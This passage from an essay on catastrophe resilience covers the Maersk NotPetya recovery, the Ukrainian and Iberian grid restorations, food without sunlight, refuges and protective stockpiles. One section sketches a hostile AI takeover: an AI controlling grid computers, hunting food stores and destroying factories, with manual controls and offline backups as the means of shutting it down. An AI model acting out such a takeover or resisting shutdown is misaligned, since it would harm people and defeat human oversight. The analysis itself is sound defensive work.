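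If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global. A probability that close to 100% is usually hard to halve, so it makes more sense to spend money on deflecting asteroids or securing food than on the response layer. In most other cases, each layer becomes more expensive to improve once defenders have taken the cheap steps. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large budget should usually cover all three layers.

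The multiplication is correct as long as g and e describe the catastrophes that get through. It is wrong if planners estimate g and e from ordinary disasters and then apply them to an attacker that can defeat several layers. Suppose one catastrophe in a hundred is the work of a hostile AI, which has a 90% chance of overcoming the response and then a 50% chance of overcoming resilience. The other 99 have the same g and e as before. The total risk of extinction is then about 0.055%, more than five times the first estimate, and the AI accounts for 82% of it. Shelters and food stocks that halved e for the ordinary disasters would reduce the total by only 9%.

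Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out interactions between layers. They also note that an attacker trying to kill everyone could anticipate and counter people's survival plans.

### Maersk and the server in Lagos

On June 27, 2017, the Danish shipping company Maersk lost almost all its Windows computers to NotPetya, malware that looked like ransomware but encrypted data irreversibly. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes how the malware entered through an update to tax software in Maersk's Ukrainian office. It spread through the company's network in seven minutes and disabled computers worldwide within about an hour. Staff had to work manually, and 17 port terminals had problems with their cranes and gates.

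The most serious loss was Active Directory, the database that controls who can use which computers. Maersk had copies in many places but had not planned for losing them all at once. One copy survived because a power cut had taken its server offline. Bekker (2018) places this server in Ghana, as most accounts do. Two Maersk security executives, who are probably the better witnesses, place it in Lagos, Nigeria (Infosecurity Magazine, *#Infosec2025*, 2025; Dark Reading, *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*). Staff flew the server to Copenhagen and used it to rebuild the network.

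Maersk was also lucky that NotPetya didn't infect its mainframes, Linux machines or main storage network. The company still had backups of its data, although the index to them was on an infected server. Maersk restored its global applications in 13 days and everything else over several weeks. It replaced 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers. A former executive cited by Idaho National Laboratory said the attack cost $350 million, of which only $30 million was for recovery. Maersk's chair instead said the company reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days, according to BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory*.

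A local security firm also helped Maersk's staff work out what the malware did, and suppliers still had computers to sell. If every large company had needed 49,000 new computers that week, Maersk would have waited much longer.

### Closing breakers by hand in Ukraine

On December 23, 2015, hackers took remote control of equipment at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers at more than 50 substations, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) on the attack. About 225,000 customers lost power.

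The distributors stopped relying on their control systems because they were still infected. Workers went to the substations, switched the equipment to manual and closed the breakers by hand. SANS, an American cybersecurity training organization, reported that all customers had power again within three to six hours. The computers took much longer to repair, and CISA noted in an alert that the distributors were still operating under constraints after the power was back.

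The distributors could recover quickly because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them. SANS warned that utilities with more automation might not be able to restore large areas this way. The distributors also needed little outside help, because the hackers had cut off local distribution but left the national grid running, so power was available when workers closed the breakers. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the outage as minor on the scale of the whole power system.

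### Restarting Spain and Portugal

Spain and Portugal had no such electricity to draw on when the mainland's entire power system failed at 12:33 on April 28, 2025. The cause was a runaway rise in voltage, not an attack. Both countries had automatic systems that disconnect some customers in an emergency, but these couldn't stop this kind of collapse, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

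Restarting a grid is difficult because most power stations need electricity to start. A few, often hydroelectric, can make a "black start" without it. Engineers use each of these to power a small area, called an island, and then join the islands together.

ENTSO-E (2025) published a preliminary timeline of the restart. Operators reconnected a line from France after 11 minutes and the link to Morocco after half an hour. Meanwhile, Spanish hydroelectric plants began black starts, and by 15:30 Spain had eight working islands, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's two black-start plants failed at first, then succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26. An hour later, a line from Spain sped up the Portuguese restart. Operators finished restoring the transmission grid after about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. By 07:00 the next day, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had restored 99.95%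 of demand.

The head of the expert panel called the recovery "quite rapid", but he recommended more black-start tests and telecommunications that work for at least 24 hours in a blackout (ECO News, *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*, 2026). Portugal's failed attempts are a good reason for the tests. Spain might have restarted without its neighbors, but probably more slowly. An attack that shut down the whole European grid would have removed France's help. An attack that destroyed large transformers could have left places without power for months, because manufacturers often take more than a year to deliver new ones.

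### Food without sunlight

No country has had to recover from a disaster that also devastated the rest of the world, so evidence about larger disasters comes mainly from models. Food is the most studied problem. A nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid could fill the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight for years. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could starve after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They assumed that countries would stop trading food and that fires would send 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, though researchers disagree about how much soot would get that high.

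The world's usual grain stocks would last about six months if everyone could get a fair share. A person can survive on about 220 kilograms of grain a year, so 8 billion people need nearly 1.8 billion tonnes, and the world usually stores about 0.9 billion tonnes. A five-year reserve would take about 9 billion tonnes, which would cost more than $2 trillion at $250 a tonne, before storage.

In their book *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce proposed the cheaper approach of making food that needs little sunlight, such as sugar from wood or protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Seaweed could also grow in dim light. Florian Jehn and colleagues estimated in 2024 that seaweed farms could expand within 9 to 14 months to supply the equivalent of 45% of human food demand, counting seaweed used for animal feed and fuel. This assumes there are enough ships,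 rope and workers. People can't live mainly on seaweed because it contains too much iodine. Food stocks would still have to last until the new farms and factories were working, so governments would need to begin rationing at once.

### Islands and protective equipment

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island countries as possible refuges from extreme pandemics, and Australia, New Zealand and Iceland did well. A refuge has to close its borders before the pathogen arrives and then manage without most imports. Closing borders worked for American Samoa, which kept out the 1918 flu with a strict quarantine while about a fifth of the people in neighboring Western Samoa died. Managing without those imports may be harder. New Zealand, for example, grows far more food than it needs but imports all its refined fuel.

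If five islands each had an independent 30% chance of keeping a pathogen out, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 83%. But a pathogen that spread undetected for a year would probably reach all five before anyone closed a border.

Purpose-built shelters are more controversial. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite Karim Jebari's proposal for isolated, permanently occupied underground refuges, and Nick Beckstead's reply that these would add little because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some protection. Beckstead's point is fair for a short disaster but weaker for one that lasts years, since a submarine carries only months of food.

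Stockpiles of protective equipment are meant instead to keep essential services running, so that less needs rebuilding. A respirator hardens its wearer, but it also preserves the workforce that recovery depends on. Anjali Gopal and colleagues argued in 2023 that governments should have enough highly protective equipment for every worker who supplies food, water, power or public order.

This could be affordable. In a country with 50 million such workers, giving each one a disposable mask every day for six months would take 9 billion masks. Reusable rubber respirators with spare filters, at roughly $50 a set, would cost $2.5 billion and last for years. The plan depends on the respirators fitting, and on workers wearing them properly and still coming to work when their families are at risk. Governments also have to maintain the stock. In March 2020, American officials estimated that the national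 stockpile held about 1% of the respirators that a severe pandemic would require.

### Recovery while a hostile AI survives

Recovery measures do almost nothing against a hostile AI that has won control. After an asteroid impact the dust eventually settles, and a pathogen runs out of people to infect, so survivors with seeds, tools and knowledge can begin to rebuild. A hostile AI would still be there, and it could find the food stores, send drones to the islands and destroy any factory that threatened it. Even sanctuary technologies help only against an opponent that can't or won't use enough force to stop people from using them.

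Recovery can help more if people are still able to shut the AI down. Suppose it has taken over the computers that run a country's power grid, and the only sure way to remove it is to switch them all off. A government that can run the grid by hand might switch them off within hours, but one that can't would have to choose between leaving the AI in control and leaving its people without power or water. Once the AI was gone, engineers would need clean copies of the software, stored offline before the attack. Manual controls and offline backups therefore make it practical to interrupt a takeover, but only while people can still switch the computers off.

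### Whether recovery takes money from hardening

For losses that people can survive, hardening and recovery are partly substitutes. Suppose a port has a 20% chance each year of a cyberattack that would cost it $300 million. Better software would halve the chance, and offline backups would cut the damage to $50 million. The table shows the expected yearly loss.

| | No offline backups | Offline backups |
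|---|---|---|
| Old software | $60 million | $10 million |
| Better software | $30 million | $5 million |

Good recovery can weaken an owner's reason to harden even when money is plentiful. Better software saves the port $30 million a year without backups, but only $5 million with them. If the software costs $10 million a year, a port that already has backups won't buy it. That is sensible for the port, but it leaves a vulnerable network that an attacker could use against a hospital or a power station.

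Recovery can also make attacks less rewarding. Suppose criminals spend $100,000 on each attack and demand a ransom of $1 million. If 30% of victims pay, an attack brings in $300,000 on average. If backups reduce that share to 5%, it brings in $50,000 and the criminals lose money. A state that wants to cause panic also gains less from a three-hour blackout than from a three-week one. This adds to deterrence by partial failure, though it does not deter attackers who steal secrets or want to kill people.

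The backups have to be out of the attacker's reach. Maersk's security chief said that NotPetya was designed to destroy online backups. Deliberately keeping an offline copy of the directory would have cost Maersk very little compared with the $350 million it lost. Practicing manual operation and testing black starts are also cheap, so these measures take little money away from hardening.

The conflict is real for the largest projects. A five-year grain reserve would cost $2 trillion, more than ten times the cost of far-UVC lamps for the busiest tenth of the world's floor space, at $100 a lamp. For a government worried mainly about engineered pandemics, the lamps would be the better purchase if trials showed that they worked. But they would not help if a volcanic eruption blocked sunlight, and nobody knows how to prevent an eruption. Rationing plans and research on foods that need little light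 would give some protection against that disaster for a tiny fraction of the reserve's price.
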